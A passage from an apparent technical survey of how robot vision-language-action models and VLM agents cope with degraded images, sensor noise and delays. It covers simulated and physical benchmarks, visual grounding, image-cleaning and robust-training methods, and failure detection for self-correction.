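The most harmful perturbation was a visual one, in which a shape covered 10%, 20% or 40% of the image. Models kept an average of 33% of their success under it. They kept an average of 39.10% when noise was added to the reported position and angle of the gripper, or "end-effector", with a typical position error of 1, 3 or 5 centimetres depending on severity. They kept 45.93% under motion blur and 47.72% when the arm carried out each command one, three or five steps late.

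Delay can ruin a movement even when the model's perception and planning are perfect. If the model takes a new image while earlier commands are still waiting to run, it may repeat a movement that is already queued, and the arm then overshoots. Dropping 5% to 20% of the commands did less harm than delay, with average retention of 70%, perhaps because the arm only falls short and the next image shows the remaining distance.

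Delay also affected every model to a similar degree, with retention between 42% and 59%, whereas retention under motion blur ranged from 2% to 69%. Gripper error in centimetres can't be compared directly with blur in pixels, but these figures show that a robot with perfect images could still fail often.

The result for gripper readings is hard to interpret. When Chen and colleagues replaced all of the body readings with zeros, π0.5 still succeeded in 70.5% of episodes, UniVLA in 55% and GR00T-N1.7 in 64.5%, about the same as when only a tenth of the readings were missing. Yet severe noise in the gripper readings cut their success to 31%, 11% and 16.5%. False readings may do more harm than missing ones, or the noise may have changed more than the readings, since the benchmark's specification places noise in the robot's "state" and missing readings at the "sensor". Holding a model's outputs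 fixed and checking whether the arm still moved differently would settle this.

The retention figures also probably overstate the damage. The mildest random pixel noise in LIBERO-MOR, with a standard deviation of 1% of the brightness range, should be barely visible, yet it cut π0.5's success from 97% to 74%. The mildest compression and lighting changes had almost the same effect. Adding one unrelated object to the scene cut success to 75.5%, but adding five cut it only to 93%. Such similar losses of more than 20 points from different mild perturbations suggest that something else differed between the clean and perturbed runs. Running the perturbation code at zero severity would test this.

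If 74% is the right baseline for π0.5, the model retained about 85% of its success, not 65%. This uncertainty about the baseline doesn't affect the difference between CogACT and AVA-VLA. With moderate pixel noise, CogACT scored 65% and AVA-VLA 64.5%. CogACT retained 90% of that score, and AVA-VLA retained 77%.

### Do the rankings carry over to physical robots?

Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026) provide the closest physical comparison in *RoboSnap*. They trained π0.5 on 30 demonstrations for each of ten tasks, then ran 30 trials per task under each condition. The next table compares π0.5's retention in these trials with that of the five LIBERO-Plus models that have more than one camera.

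| Change | LIBERO-Plus, average of five models (%) | Physical robot, π0.5 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting pose | 29 | 17 |
| Camera position | 55 | 41 |
| Object position | 78 | 51 |
| Surface texture | 87 | 79 |
| Lighting | 89 | 80 |

The order is the same, but the match is inexact because the LIBERO-Plus figure for object position includes scenes with added objects, and the changes differ in size. The physical robot also succeeded in only 32.7% of unperturbed trials, and in 5.7% when its starting pose was changed. Still, each condition had 300 trials, enough to show that changes in pose, viewpoint and position reduced success more than changes in appearance did. The difference between texture (25.7%) and lighting (26.3%) could easily be chance.

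Morgan and colleagues repeated five of their simulated tasks on a physical arm with ACT, using seven conditions and 20 trials for each combination. Simulated scores explained only about half the variation in physical scores ($R^2 = 0.49$). Retention matched better between simulation and the physical arm, differing by 12.3 points on average. They changed colours, lighting, object size and the instruction but not the camera or the starting pose, so their test can't confirm which changes do the most harm.

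The effect of clutter seems to carry over less well to physical robots. Unrelated objects did the least harm of any perturbation in LIBERO-MOR. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found that on physical robots they did the most harm among the factors it tested, and lighting did the least. Its models had learned from simulated data, which may have left them less prepared for clutter on a real table.

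*LIBERO-VPro* includes 200 physical trials with two models on two tasks. As in simulation, both models were highly sensitive to missing camera views, objects in unfamiliar places and contradictions between cameras. The effect of outdated images was less consistent across tasks and models. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Morgan and colleagues blurred the images, falsified the gripper's position or delayed its commands in their physical tests. Those tests therefore don't show whether sensor noise would still rank above lighting, or whether a noisy gripper reading would do as much harm as it did in LIBERO-MOR.

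## Visual grounding: marking, cleaning and training on imperfect images

The models in LIBERO-Plus often failed even when the image was sharp and the target was clearly visible. Such failures can come from poor visual grounding, where a model does not tie words and plans to the right objects and states in the image. Researchers have tried to improve grounding by marking objects in the image, cleaning the image before the agent acts, and training the agent on imperfect images.

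### Plans that don't match the scene

When an agent holds a mug in front of a table, a VLM can mistake it for a mug lying on the table, and the agent may then try to pick up something it already holds. GPT-4o made the same type of mistake in AsgardBench when it took reflections on a stove for flames. The simulator's images were clean in both cases, so a better camera would not have helped.

A plan can also use an object that isn't there. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 2,574 prompts from two simulated environments, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. Each prompt gives a household task and lists the objects in the scene and their states. The model has to write the goal in a formal language, for example that the soap should be inside the washing machine.

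The researchers created a mismatch in each prompt by mentioning an absent object in the task, removing a necessary object from the list, replacing the listed names with synonyms, or swapping the whole list for one from an unrelated scene. They checked whether the model's goal contained the object or name that was missing from the list. The table shows the percentage of the time that it did in VirtualHome.

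| Model | Absent object mentioned | Necessary object removed | Synonyms | Unrelated scene |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0 | 8 | 7 | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 46 | 37 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 31 | 27 | 61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 | 47 | 22 | 60 |
| Llama 3 8B | 61 | 37 | 27 | 66 |

The rates were much lower in BEHAVIOR. With an unrelated scene, GPT-4o's rate was 10% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was zero. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the difference to BEHAVIOR's instructions, which describe simple placing tasks. VirtualHome has tasks such as writing an email, where the model has to infer that it needs a computer and keyboard.

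Some of these errors are harmless. One instruction warned the robot not to bump into a printer that wasn't there, and the model's goal of not touching the printer counted as a hallucination. A model that writes "bucket" when the list says "pail" has identified the right object, although a program that needs exact names would reject the goal. The results for unrelated scenes are more serious, because the model plans a task that can't be done with the listed objects.

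A model can avoid naming absent objects and still produce a plan that doesn't make sense. One model, asked to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom without one, turned on the shower. When the scene was unrelated to the task and the model named no absent object, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused or left the goal empty 66% of the time, compared with 19% for Llama 3.3 70B.

*HEAL* treats refusal as the right answer when a necessary object is missing, which makes sense only if the list of objects is complete. A robot's camera shows one part of one room, so a missing washing machine may be in the next room. An agent that refused whenever its current list lacked a necessary object would do badly in PRISM, where it has to search several rooms.

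A smaller test compared images with text in three VLMs of 7 to 12 billion parameters. When the task mentioned an absent object, the models included it 32% to 47% of the time with only an image of the scene, 30% to 41% with only the list of objects, and 24% to 36% with both. The list was a form of oracle perception, yet replacing the image with it lowered each model's rate by only 2 to 5 points. Most of these errors therefore came from how the models handled the instruction rather than from what they failed to see.

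Telling a model exactly what was missing helped more. In unrelated scenes, Llama 3 8B's rate fell from 66% to 59% after a general warning that its answer didn't match the scene, and to 25% when the warning named the absent objects. Such a warning depends on a correct record of the scene, as do AsgardBench's detailed error messages.

### How well VLMs read difficult scenes

*RoboStressBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 VLMs on 7,183 examples with four sources of difficulty: unusual viewpoints, bad lighting, materials such as transparent plastic, and geometry such as stacked or partly hidden objects. The models answered multiple-choice questions, pointed at objects or drew boxes around them. They didn't act, so the test measures only how well they read a single image.

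The best model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, scored 58.1%. GPT-5.5 scored 46.2% and Gemini 3.1 scored 44.8%. These figures don't measure how much the difficult conditions lowered scores, because most of the images have no easier version to compare with. But for part of the benchmark, Wu and colleagues used image-editing models to add a difficulty to an ordinary picture, then asked the same question about both versions.

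| Model family | Original image (%) | Edited image (%) | Retention (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL | 51.0 | 35.5 | 70 |
| Qwen3.5 | 53.5 | 36.8 | 69 |
| Qwen3.6 | 64.3 | 40.1 | 62 |
| InternVL3.5 | 10.0 | 9.9 | 99 |
| Molmo2 | 12.2 | 11.5 | 94 |

The three Qwen families lost 15 to 24 points. The other two scored too low for their retention to be very informative. There are no paired results for GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1.

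The overall scores also depend on a very strict rule for boxes. The benchmark measures overlap as the area shared by the predicted and correct boxes, divided by the area that either covers, and for its main score it requires 0.95. If a box has the right size but sits too far to one side by a fraction $s$ of its width, then

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1-s}{1+s}$$

The overlap falls below 0.95 once $s$ exceeds 2.6%. For a mug 8 centimetres wide, that is 2 millimetres, an error most grippers could tolerate. Only 15.0% of GPT-5.5's boxes met the strict rule, but 80.3% reached an overlap of 0.5. Wu and colleagues also limited every answer to 64 tokens, which may have cut off models that reason before answering.

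Most models scored lowest on stacked objects, and no model exceeded 28.3% on them. As in RobustNav, the most harmful condition depended on the task. Geometry did the most harm when a model had to locate something, but for several models, difficult materials or viewpoints did more harm on planning questions.

*VLM-RobustBench* tested 15 VLMs with 133 combinations of corruption and severity, and found that how bad an image looked only weakly predicted how difficult it was for the models. A system that repairs the images that look worst to a person could therefore end up repairing images the model can already read.

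### Marks that show what and where

EmbodiedBench draws detection boxes around the objects in its manipulation images, which should help a model match each object to its coordinates in the text. When Yang and colleagues removed the boxes, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 39.6% to 27.1% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 37.5% to 29.2%. These rates are consistent with 48 tasks, which would mean GPT-4o completed six fewer and Claude four fewer. If no other tasks changed outcome, chance alone would make all the changes go in the same direction about one time in 32 for GPT-4o and one time in eight for Claude. The boxes probably help, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

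The translucent hand in AsgardBench shows that the agent is holding a mug, which would otherwise seem to lie on the table. Success rates fell for every model that Tupini and colleagues tested without the hand.

The simulator tracks what the agent holds, so its information about the hand is always correct. A physical robot could get much the same information from its gripper, because the fingers close further on nothing than on a mug. Darkness and blur don't affect that reading, but they do affect a detector, which works from the same pixels as the VLM. In a dark image, the detector's boxes are most likely to be missing or wrong where they would help the VLM most.

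A missing box may do little harm, since the model can still use the unmarked image, but a box on the wrong object could be worse than none. Suppose that each task depends on one box, that all the boxes in the original test were right, and that a wrong box always causes failure. If a share $q$ of the boxes is wrong, GPT-4o succeeds in

$$39.6\% \times (1-q)$$

of tasks. This drops below its score without boxes when $q$ exceeds 32%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the limit is 22%.

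On the difficult images in RoboStressBench, about a fifth of GPT-5.5's boxes had less than half the overlap of a perfect match with the target. That error rate would remove most of Claude's benefit under these assumptions. The true limit may be higher, because noise would also lower the score of a model without boxes. To find it, a researcher could blur the manipulation images and compare scores with boxes from a detector that sees the blurred image, with boxes from the simulator, and with no boxes.

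### Removing distractions before the robot acts

A VLA can also fail because it reacts to something irrelevant, such as an orange beside the carrot it should pick up. *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (Hancock, Ren and Majumdar, 2024) introduces BYOVLA ("Bring Your Own VLA"), a method that edits such objects out of the image without changing the VLA.

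GPT-4o first looks at the scene and lists the objects and backgrounds that don't matter for the task. A segmentation model then finds the pixels that belong to each one. To learn which of them influence the VLA, BYOVLA blurs one object at a time and measures how much the planned movement changes:

$$\Delta(r) = \frac{1}{KT}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\lVert a_t^k - \tilde a_t^k \right\rVert$$

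Here $a_t^k$ is the planned shift of the gripper at step $t$ with the original image, and $\tilde a_t^k$ is the shift with region $r$ blurred. $T$ is the number of steps in the plan. The method averages over $K$ samples because some VLAs choose movements partly at random.

If $\Delta$ is at least 2 millimetres, an inpainting model replaces the object with a plausible background. For walls and other backgrounds, BYOVLA uses pixel noise instead of blur and a threshold of 1 millimetre. It recolours the region until the VLA no longer reacts to it.

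Hancock and colleagues tested this on a physical arm in a toy kitchen. Octo, a small VLA, put a carrot on a plate in 67% of trials. Adding five irrelevant objects cut its success by 40%, apparently in percentage points. BYOVLA brought success back to about the original level, but erasing every irrelevant object did not. In one comparison, Octo succeeded after BYOVLA removed a towel, an orange and a doughnut, but failed when the version that erased every irrelevant object also removed a knife and a cup.

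The researchers suggest that because Octo had trained on cluttered kitchens, a heavily edited scene resembled its training data less than the cluttered scene did. Their second experiment doesn't show the same advantage for selective editing. Distractions lowered OpenVLA's success rate at putting an aubergine in a pot from 100% to 60%, and both versions of the method raised it by 20 to 25 points, or three or four of the 15 trials per condition. GPT-4o often missed some of the distractions, particularly metal lids on the stove.

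These tests favoured BYOVLA somewhat, because the researchers chose distractions that weakened the VLA and adjusted the threshold in the same kitchen they used for testing. The editing took about two seconds, while Octo can choose actions 13 times a second, so in most trials BYOVLA checked the VLA's sensitivity only once, at the start. This worked in a scene where nothing moved except the robot and the object it was handling.

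### How far image cleaning carries over to noise

*RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu et al., 2025) reports tests of BYOVLA with π0 on LIBERO tasks. BYOVLA raised success from 20.8% to 43.1% when a tenth of the pixels were stuck at black or white, and from 51.4% to 58.7% with random pixel noise. It lowered success from 61.7% to 54.2% when colours were altered. The average gain over six image corruptions was only 4 percentage points.

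Guo and colleagues criticise BYOVLA for handling mainly static visual artefacts. Motion blur, for example, can hide whether a piece of bread has reached the plate, and the robot may then try to grasp it again. Erasing irrelevant objects can't restore that information. The criticism is consistent with the limits that Hancock and colleagues set out for their own method. But the simulated comparison left BYOVLA, which was designed for distractions, little room to improve results, because π0 already succeeded in 93.1% of episodes with irrelevant objects in the scene.

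They also report that their own method took about 11 seconds per episode and that BYOVLA took 50.6 times as long, which implies more than nine minutes. Much of that time presumably comes from repeating the sensitivity check and the calls to outside models, which Hancock and colleagues mostly made once per episode.

StressDART, a more recent cleaning method from Wu and colleagues, is for VLMs that answer questions, not for robot control. A VLM identifies the main difficulty in the image, an editing model tries to correct it, and the VLM answers from both versions. The correction might be to brighten an underexposed image or to crop and enlarge a small object. Qwen3-VL-4B's score rose from 43.2% to 48.9% with only the corrected image and to 49.0% with both.

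Part of this gain may come from undoing artificial edits. Wu and colleagues used Qwen-Image-Edit both in StressDART and as one of two tools for creating difficult images. Edited images make up 36% of the benchmark. Separate results for photographs of naturally difficult scenes would show whether the method works on them too. Some corrections also turned right answers into wrong ones by changing details that mattered.

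Such changes could be more damaging to an agent that acts on a series of images, as Zhang and Chen found when they cleaned NaVid's images one by one.

### Training a policy to give the same action

RobustVLA changes the policy instead of the image. It trains the VLA to produce the same action from degraded observations that it should produce from clean ones. Guo and colleagues developed it mainly for π0, which starts with random numbers and adjusts them in steps until they form a movement. A network $v$ learns the direction of these adjustments from demonstrations.

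Let $o$ be the images and instruction, $A^\tau$ a partly adjusted movement, and $u$ the direction that leads to the demonstrated movement. The standard training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} = \mathbb{E}\left\lVert v(A^\tau,o)-u\right\rVert^2$$

RobustVLA adds a loss for a perturbed observation $\omega(o)$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}} = \lambda_{\text{in}}\,\mathbb{E}\left\lVert v(A^\tau,\omega(o))-u\right\rVert^2$$

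The weight $\lambda_{\text{in}}$ is 1. The target $u$ is the same in both formulas, so the policy is trained to produce the same movement from clean and perturbed observations. RobustVLA also makes small pixel changes, chosen to increase the loss. A third term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$, prepares the policy for faulty movements. To compute it, RobustVLA adds the most harmful small error it can find to the demonstrated action. The full loss is the sum of the three terms.

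The policy has to practise with many kinds of perturbation, and some need more practice than others. RobustVLA treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit, a problem named after a gambler who must decide which slot machine to play next. At training step $n$, it picks the perturbation $i$ with the highest value of

$$r_i + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{N_i}}$$

Here $r_i$ measures how much perturbation $i$ increases the loss compared with a clean observation, and $N_i$ is the number of times the rule has chosen it. The second part is a bonus for perturbations it has rarely tried. With $\alpha = 1$ and $n = 100$, a perturbation chosen 40 times gets a bonus of 0.34, while one chosen 4 times gets 1.07. The rule therefore concentrates on harmful perturbations but still returns to the others. (The paper's pseudocode gives the rule the negative of the loss, which would favour mild perturbations. This is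 probably a slip, since the text and formulas use the increase in loss.)

### Gains in simulation

The table shows π0's success rates in LIBERO, in per cent. "Random choice" is a version trained on randomly selected input perturbations, without the bandit rule or the protection against faulty movements. The last row covers all 17 perturbations in the test, including changes to the instruction and the robot's movements.

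| Condition | π0 | BYOVLA | Random choice | RobustVLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No perturbation | 96.0 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 95.5 |
| Random pixel noise | 51.4 | 58.7 | 64.1 | 93.8 |
| Dead pixels | 20.8 | 43.1 | 54.5 | 93.8 |
| Motion blur | 93.7 | 95.2 | 88.7 | 95.5 |
| Altered colours | 61.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 | 69.5 |
| Rotated image | 73.3 | 77.7 | 85.9 | 94.4 |
| Shifted image | 74.6 | 70.4 | 72.3 | 92.7 |
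| Irrelevant objects | 93.1 | 93.7 | 80.8 | 94.2 |
| Lighting | 94.3 | 95.0 | 89.0 | 95.6 |
| Average of 17 | 62.6 | 64.0 | 61.8 | 76.6 |

RobustVLA raised the average by 14 points and lowered the clean score by only half a point. Nearly half of the total gain came from better results under random pixel noise and dead pixels. Results under motion blur and lighting changes barely moved, because π0 already handled both at the severity Guo and colleagues used.

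Training on random perturbations did slightly worse on average than no such training. It helped with pixel noise but lowered success by 12 points when irrelevant objects were present. Guo and colleagues suggest that this version learned to handle a few easy perturbations but became worse at handling others. Removing only the bandit rule from RobustVLA reduced its average from 76.6% to 69.3%, so the choice of perturbation seems to matter a lot.

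The gains were much smaller when the noise affected the arm's movements, with π0's average success rising from 44% to 53% over five such perturbations. Guo and colleagues call action the most fragile part of these systems, but in LIBERO-MOR, changes to the action did less harm on average than changes to the image. The two benchmarks use different disturbances. For example, LIBERO-MOR delays and drops commands, while RobustVLA's test adds a constant error to every command.

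The method raised OpenVLA's average from 34.4% to 47.6%. Success with random pixel noise rose from 0.8% to 60.9%, but success under changed lighting rose by only half a percentage point. Guo and colleagues don't report a clean score for this version, so we don't know how much the training reduced OpenVLA's performance on clean inputs, if at all. For π0, doubling the limit on the errors added to demonstrated actions lowered the clean score to 93.9% without improving the average under faulty movements.

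As with NavTrust's mitigations, the policy seems to have trained on many of the kinds of perturbation it was later tested on. One exception was an external push on the arm. RobustVLA raised success under it from 37.1% to 40.8%, a much weaker result than for pixel noise.

### Gains on a physical robot

Guo and colleagues also trained policies for four tasks on a physical arm, with 25 demonstrations per task. Every policy succeeded in every trial without perturbations. When perturbations were added, RobustVLA's success rate was 65.6 percentage points higher than the best alternative's. The design implies 160 perturbed trials per method, so the difference is about 105 trials and can't be due to chance alone.

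More demonstrations narrowed the gap. The table shows success under perturbation for one task, picking up a blue bowl.

| Demonstrations | π0 (%) | RobustVLA (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 37.5 | 92.5 |
| 50 | 60.0 | 92.5 |
| 100 | 65.0 | 95.0 |

These rates are consistent with 40 trials per condition. Assuming that number, the 95% Wilson intervals with 100 demonstrations are about 50% to 78% for π0 and 84% to 99% for RobustVLA, so adding ordinary demonstrations didn't substitute for training on perturbations.

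The lighting changes and irrelevant objects were physical, but the image corruptions were the same digital ones used in the simulation. The experiment therefore shows that the method works on a physical arm, but not that it can handle noise from a failing camera or bad exposure. It also does not compare RobustVLA with π0 trained on randomly perturbed images, so it is unclear how much of the large gain depends on RobustVLA's particular method.

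Training for the same action also assumes that the perturbation leaves the right action unchanged. This holds for dead pixels, but an added object may block the arm's path, and a shifted image may cut off the target. If the policy must still produce the demonstrated movement, it may learn to repeat trained movements with little use of the image, as some models in LIBERO-Plus did. None of the 17 perturbations changes the goal, so Fei and colleagues' test with a different target object would help show whether RobustVLA makes a policy better at using imperfect images or less dependent on them.

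## Self-correction: noticing a failed action and trying again

Training on noisy images and editing out distractions both aim to prevent mistakes, but neither helps once a mistake has happened, such as when a gripper closes beside a mug instead of around it. The agent then has to notice the failure and respond, often using the same imperfect camera that contributed to the mistake.

An agent can correct itself within an episode by checking what its last action did, then repeating the action or changing the plan. Between episodes, it can learn from written reflections, as in Reflexion. Learning between episodes suits simulators, which can reset the room, better than real kitchens, where some mistakes, such as dropping an egg, can't be undone. During training, an expert can replace the agent's mistaken actions with better ones, as EMMA's expert did, but the trained agent doesn't have this help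 when it later misreads an image.

### How much one retry is worth

Suppose an action succeeds with probability $a$. A checker flags a failure with probability $d$ and a success with probability $f$. Each flag triggers one new attempt, which also succeeds with probability $a$.

The action can end in success in three ways. It works and the checker leaves it alone, it works and then works again after a false alarm, or it fails and the retry works. Adding the three probabilities gives

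$$a(1-f) + a^2 f + (1-a)\,d\,a = a + a(1-a)(d-f)$$

The gain from checking is therefore $a(1-a)(d-f)$. With $a = 0.7$, $d = 0.8$ and $f = 0.1$, success rises from 70% to 84.7%. For a task with ten such actions, the chance that all succeed rises from about 3% to 19%.

If noise makes $d$ equal to $f$, retrying does not raise the agent's success rate. A checker that always reports success has $d = f = 0$ and never triggers a retry. One that always reports failure has $d = f = 1$ and makes the agent do everything twice.

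The formula assumes that a retry is independent of the first attempt. In practice, an action that has just failed is more likely than average to fail again, because some scenes are harder than others. Let $b$ be the chance that a retry works after a failure. If a failure followed by a success is as likely as a success followed by a failure, the gain becomes

$$(1-a)\,b\,(d-f)$$

With $b = 0.2$ instead of 0.7, the same checker raises success only to 74.2%. If the error is fully systematic, $b$ is zero and retrying is useless.

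The formula also assumes that the agent can undo a failure. If half of all failures are permanent, such as breaking a glass, success rises only to 76.3%. But false alarms may do less harm than the formula assumes. An agent that tries to pick up a mug it already holds usually just wastes a step. If every false alarm were harmless, success would reach 86.8%.

Finally, the formula doesn't account for the steps that retries use. In the original example, the checker triggers 31 extra attempts for every 100 actions, which could matter for an agent limited to 60 steps, as in PRISM.

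### Correction in EMMA and EMAC+

Yang and colleagues trained EMMA with and without the reviewing model's written advice to the expert. EMMA did better with the advice. They call the difference significant but show the success rates only in a graph.

An expert corrected EMMA's mistakes in both versions, so this test doesn't compare correction with no correction. In a different test, Yang and colleagues skipped the initial training on recorded demonstrations, and EMMA's success fell only slightly. This suggests that EMMA learned most of its skill from the corrections. But the expert always read an accurate description of the scene. If the description had listed a pear instead of an apple, the expert could have relabeled a correct action as a mistake.

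EMAC+ also revises its plan within an episode. In one example from the paper, it plans to take a spray bottle from a cabinet, reads that the action has failed, and adds a step to open the cabinet first. Ao and colleagues report that without replanning the agent kept repeating impractical actions, but they too give the comparison only as a graph. It isn't clear what they removed for this comparison, because the text describes a planner that can't change its plan after a failure, while the caption describes leaving out the language model's fine-tuning.

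An agent with a frozen language model succeeded 81.6% of the time on one set of simulated robot planning tasks and 75.3% on another, compared with 90.5% and 88.4% for the full agent. The frozen version also scored 10 to 18 points lower on questions about the scene, so some of the lost success may come from reading the scene less well rather than from correcting mistakes less well.

### Comparing the scene before and after an action

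AsgardBench's agents can check their work by comparing the images from before and after each action. Tupini and colleagues removed the earlier image for eight models, with these median success rates:

| Model | Both images (%) | Current image only (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5 | 77.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.5 | 78.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 68.8 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 32.4 | 31.5 |
| GLM-4.6V | 30.6 | 23.1 |
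| GPT-4o | 23.4 | 18.3 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 7.4 | 8.3 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 5.8 | 8.3 |

Half of the models, including the two strongest, did better without the earlier image, although Tupini and colleagues write that removing it consistently reduced performance. The largest changes, for GLM-4.6V and Gemini 3 Pro, amount to seven or eight of the 108 tasks. Since scores also vary between identical runs, the test doesn't establish that the earlier image helps.

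The agents may not have needed the earlier image, because the prompt already stated whether each action had succeeded. Kimi-K2.5 scored nearly 14 points lower without that feedback, compared with 4 points lower without the earlier image. A run without the feedback or the earlier image would better represent a robot that has only its camera. Even with both images, such a robot could miss some failures, because switching on a toaster or microwave hardly changes the picture.

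The agents also write notes to themselves, which can preserve a mistake. A model writes each note before it receives the result of its next action, so it is prompted to describe that action as an attempt. Otherwise it might record that it had put the mug down when the action had failed, and later rely on that note. Without the notes, Kimi-K2.5, Qwen3-VL and GLM-4.6V scored 3 to 8 points lower, but GPT-4o, Mistral-Large-3 and Llama-4 Maverick scored 3 to 7 points higher. Weaker models may write notes that mislead them, although Tupini and colleagues consider the results too inconsistent for a firm conclusion.

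### PerceptTwin: testing a plan before the robot moves

An agent can also look for mistakes before it acts. *PerceptTwin* (Gauthier, Morin and Paull, 2026) turns a robot's map of a real scene into a simulation. The map contains each object's description, images and position. A language model proposes a plan, and a simulated robot tries it.

If the plan breaks a rule, such as slicing an onion without holding a knife, the simulation returns an error message. GPT-5 also acts as a judge, comparing the state of the scene before and after the plan and labeling the result correct, incorrect or unsafe, with a reason. In one case, the reason given was that a pepper was on top of a cooler instead of inside it. The planner can use up to five rounds of feedback.

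| Planner | First plan succeeds (%) | Plan succeeds after feedback (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 24 | 88 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 8 | 48 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0 | 12 |

These rates cover five tasks with five runs each, so GPT-5 went from 6 successful plans out of 25 to 22 out of 25. The 95% Wilson intervals are about 11% to 43% and 70% to 96%, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. But the tasks came from only two scenes, one with blocks and one with vegetables.

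Some of the gain may come simply from having more attempts. If every plan had an independent 24% chance of success and the checker never made a mistake, GPT-5 would find a good plan within six attempts

$$1 - 0.76^6 \approx 81\%$$

of the time. The same calculation gives 39% for GPT-5 Mini. The explanations probably helped as well, especially on the hardest task, which takes at least 17 steps. GPT-5 never solved it at first but solved it in four of five runs after feedback. Telling the planner only that its plan had failed, without a reason, would separate the value of the explanations from that of the extra attempts.

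Gauthier and colleagues also scored the plans in the simulation, which contains any errors in the robot's map. If the map labels an onion as an apple, the planner, the simulation and the judge all use the same false label, so a plan could pass every check and still fail in the kitchen.

One of PerceptTwin's safety tests shows how much the judge depends on the map. PerceptTwin labelled a plastic toy as a bomb to test whether the judge would stop a harmful plan. The judge warned of an explosion, which was the right response to the map, although there was no bomb in the room. PerceptTwin is therefore good evidence that plans can be corrected, but it doesn't test whether an agent can correct its perception.

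### Can a VLM tell whether an action worked?

To correct a real action, the agent has to judge the result from what its sensors record. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) tested whether 13 VLM-based detectors could tell if a robot arm's attempt had succeeded. They used 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources. Three quarters of the failures happened naturally, and people staged or generated most of the others.

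They report balanced accuracy $B$, the average of the share of failures and the share of successes that a detector recognises. In the notation of the retry formula,

$$B = \frac{d + (1-f)}{2}, \qquad d - f = 2B - 1$$

A detector that guesses has a balanced accuracy of 0.5, which makes retries useless. The best detector, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77. Detectors trained specifically to find robot failures did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest.

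Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained Guardian, one of these specialised detectors, on failures that they generated by altering successful runs. They report leading results on three real-world benchmarks that they hadn't used in training. In FailBench, Guardian scored 0.85 on altered recordings from BridgeData V2, which also supplied some of its training data, but 0.50 on one set of natural failures by a real robot. It may have learned to recognise the alterations better than the failures themselves.

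The detector in *I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar contrast. In its own study, it was 90% accurate at noticing when a simulated robot's behaviour didn't match the instruction, but a version of it averaged 0.50 in FailBench.

The table below converts some of the FailBench scores into success rates after one retry, assuming that actions succeed 70% of the time and that retries are independent. "Assembly" is a set of tasks in which robots fit small parts together.

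| Detector | Balanced accuracy, all sources | Success after retry (%) | Balanced accuracy, assembly | Success after retry (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77 | 81.3 | 0.60 | 74.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.75 | 80.5 | 0.58 | 73.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 78.0 | 0.54 | 71.7 |
| Guardian | 0.63 | 75.5 | 0.53 | 71.3 |
| I-FailSense | 0.50 | 70.0 | 0.49 | 69.6 |

Detectors did well when a failure left an object visibly in the wrong place, but badly when success depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole, a detail that may occupy only a few dozen pixels. Navasardyan and colleagues had Gemini find the important part of the image and then judge a cropped version. This raised its average from 0.773 to 0.797, correcting 223 wrong judgments but making 160 correct ones wrong. By the retry formula, that improvement would add about one success per 100 actions.

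When the evidence was ambiguous, the detectors tended to report success. Gemini recognised only 40% of one set of 30 failures in the main test and 57% in a later run. Longer reasoning didn't remove the bias, and wrong answers tended to come with more reasoning than right ones. If blurred images have the same effect as ambiguous evidence, noise will make such detectors miss more failures without any sign of a problem.

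### Failure detection with degraded images

FailBench doesn't deliberately corrupt its recordings, and direct comparisons of failure detection on clean and degraded images seem to be rare. *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?* (Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues, 2026) includes one. Its detector is a small trained model that estimates the risk of failure from an image and the instruction, not a VLM that answers questions about what happened.

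They tested the detector on OpenVLA in LIBERO, using clean scenes and six types of corruption, including darkness, blur, fog and a moved camera. They report ROC-AUC, the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen failed episode a higher risk than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5. The detector scored between 0.49 and 0.72 on clean episodes and about 0.92 or 0.93 on corrupted ones, depending on how far the episode had progressed.

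The detector had learned which conditions usually made OpenVLA fail, so its higher score on corrupted episodes doesn't mean that corruption makes failures easier to see. It already scored 0.92 on the first image of a corrupted episode, before the robot had acted. A rule that used only the average failure rate for each combination of corruptions scored 0.86. The clean scores are also uncertain, since each test included only about 40 clean episodes.

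A checker that flagged every dark image would look accurate across a mix of dark and bright episodes, because dark episodes fail more often. Among the dark episodes, however, it would flag successes as often as failures, so $d$ would equal $f$ and retrying would gain nothing.

Other studies suggest that checkers become less reliable when the scene changes. Navasardyan and colleagues cite work in which detectors that monitor a VLA's internal activity lose accuracy with unfamiliar lighting, clutter and objects. Training on altered scenes restores only part of the lost accuracy.

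In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 VLMs on multiple-choice questions with 19 kinds of image corruption. Some models became overconfident in wrong answers. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy while making the models' confidence a worse guide to whether they were right. The models weren't judging robots, but the result suggests that an agent can't rely on a VLM's confidence to detect when an image is too poor to use.

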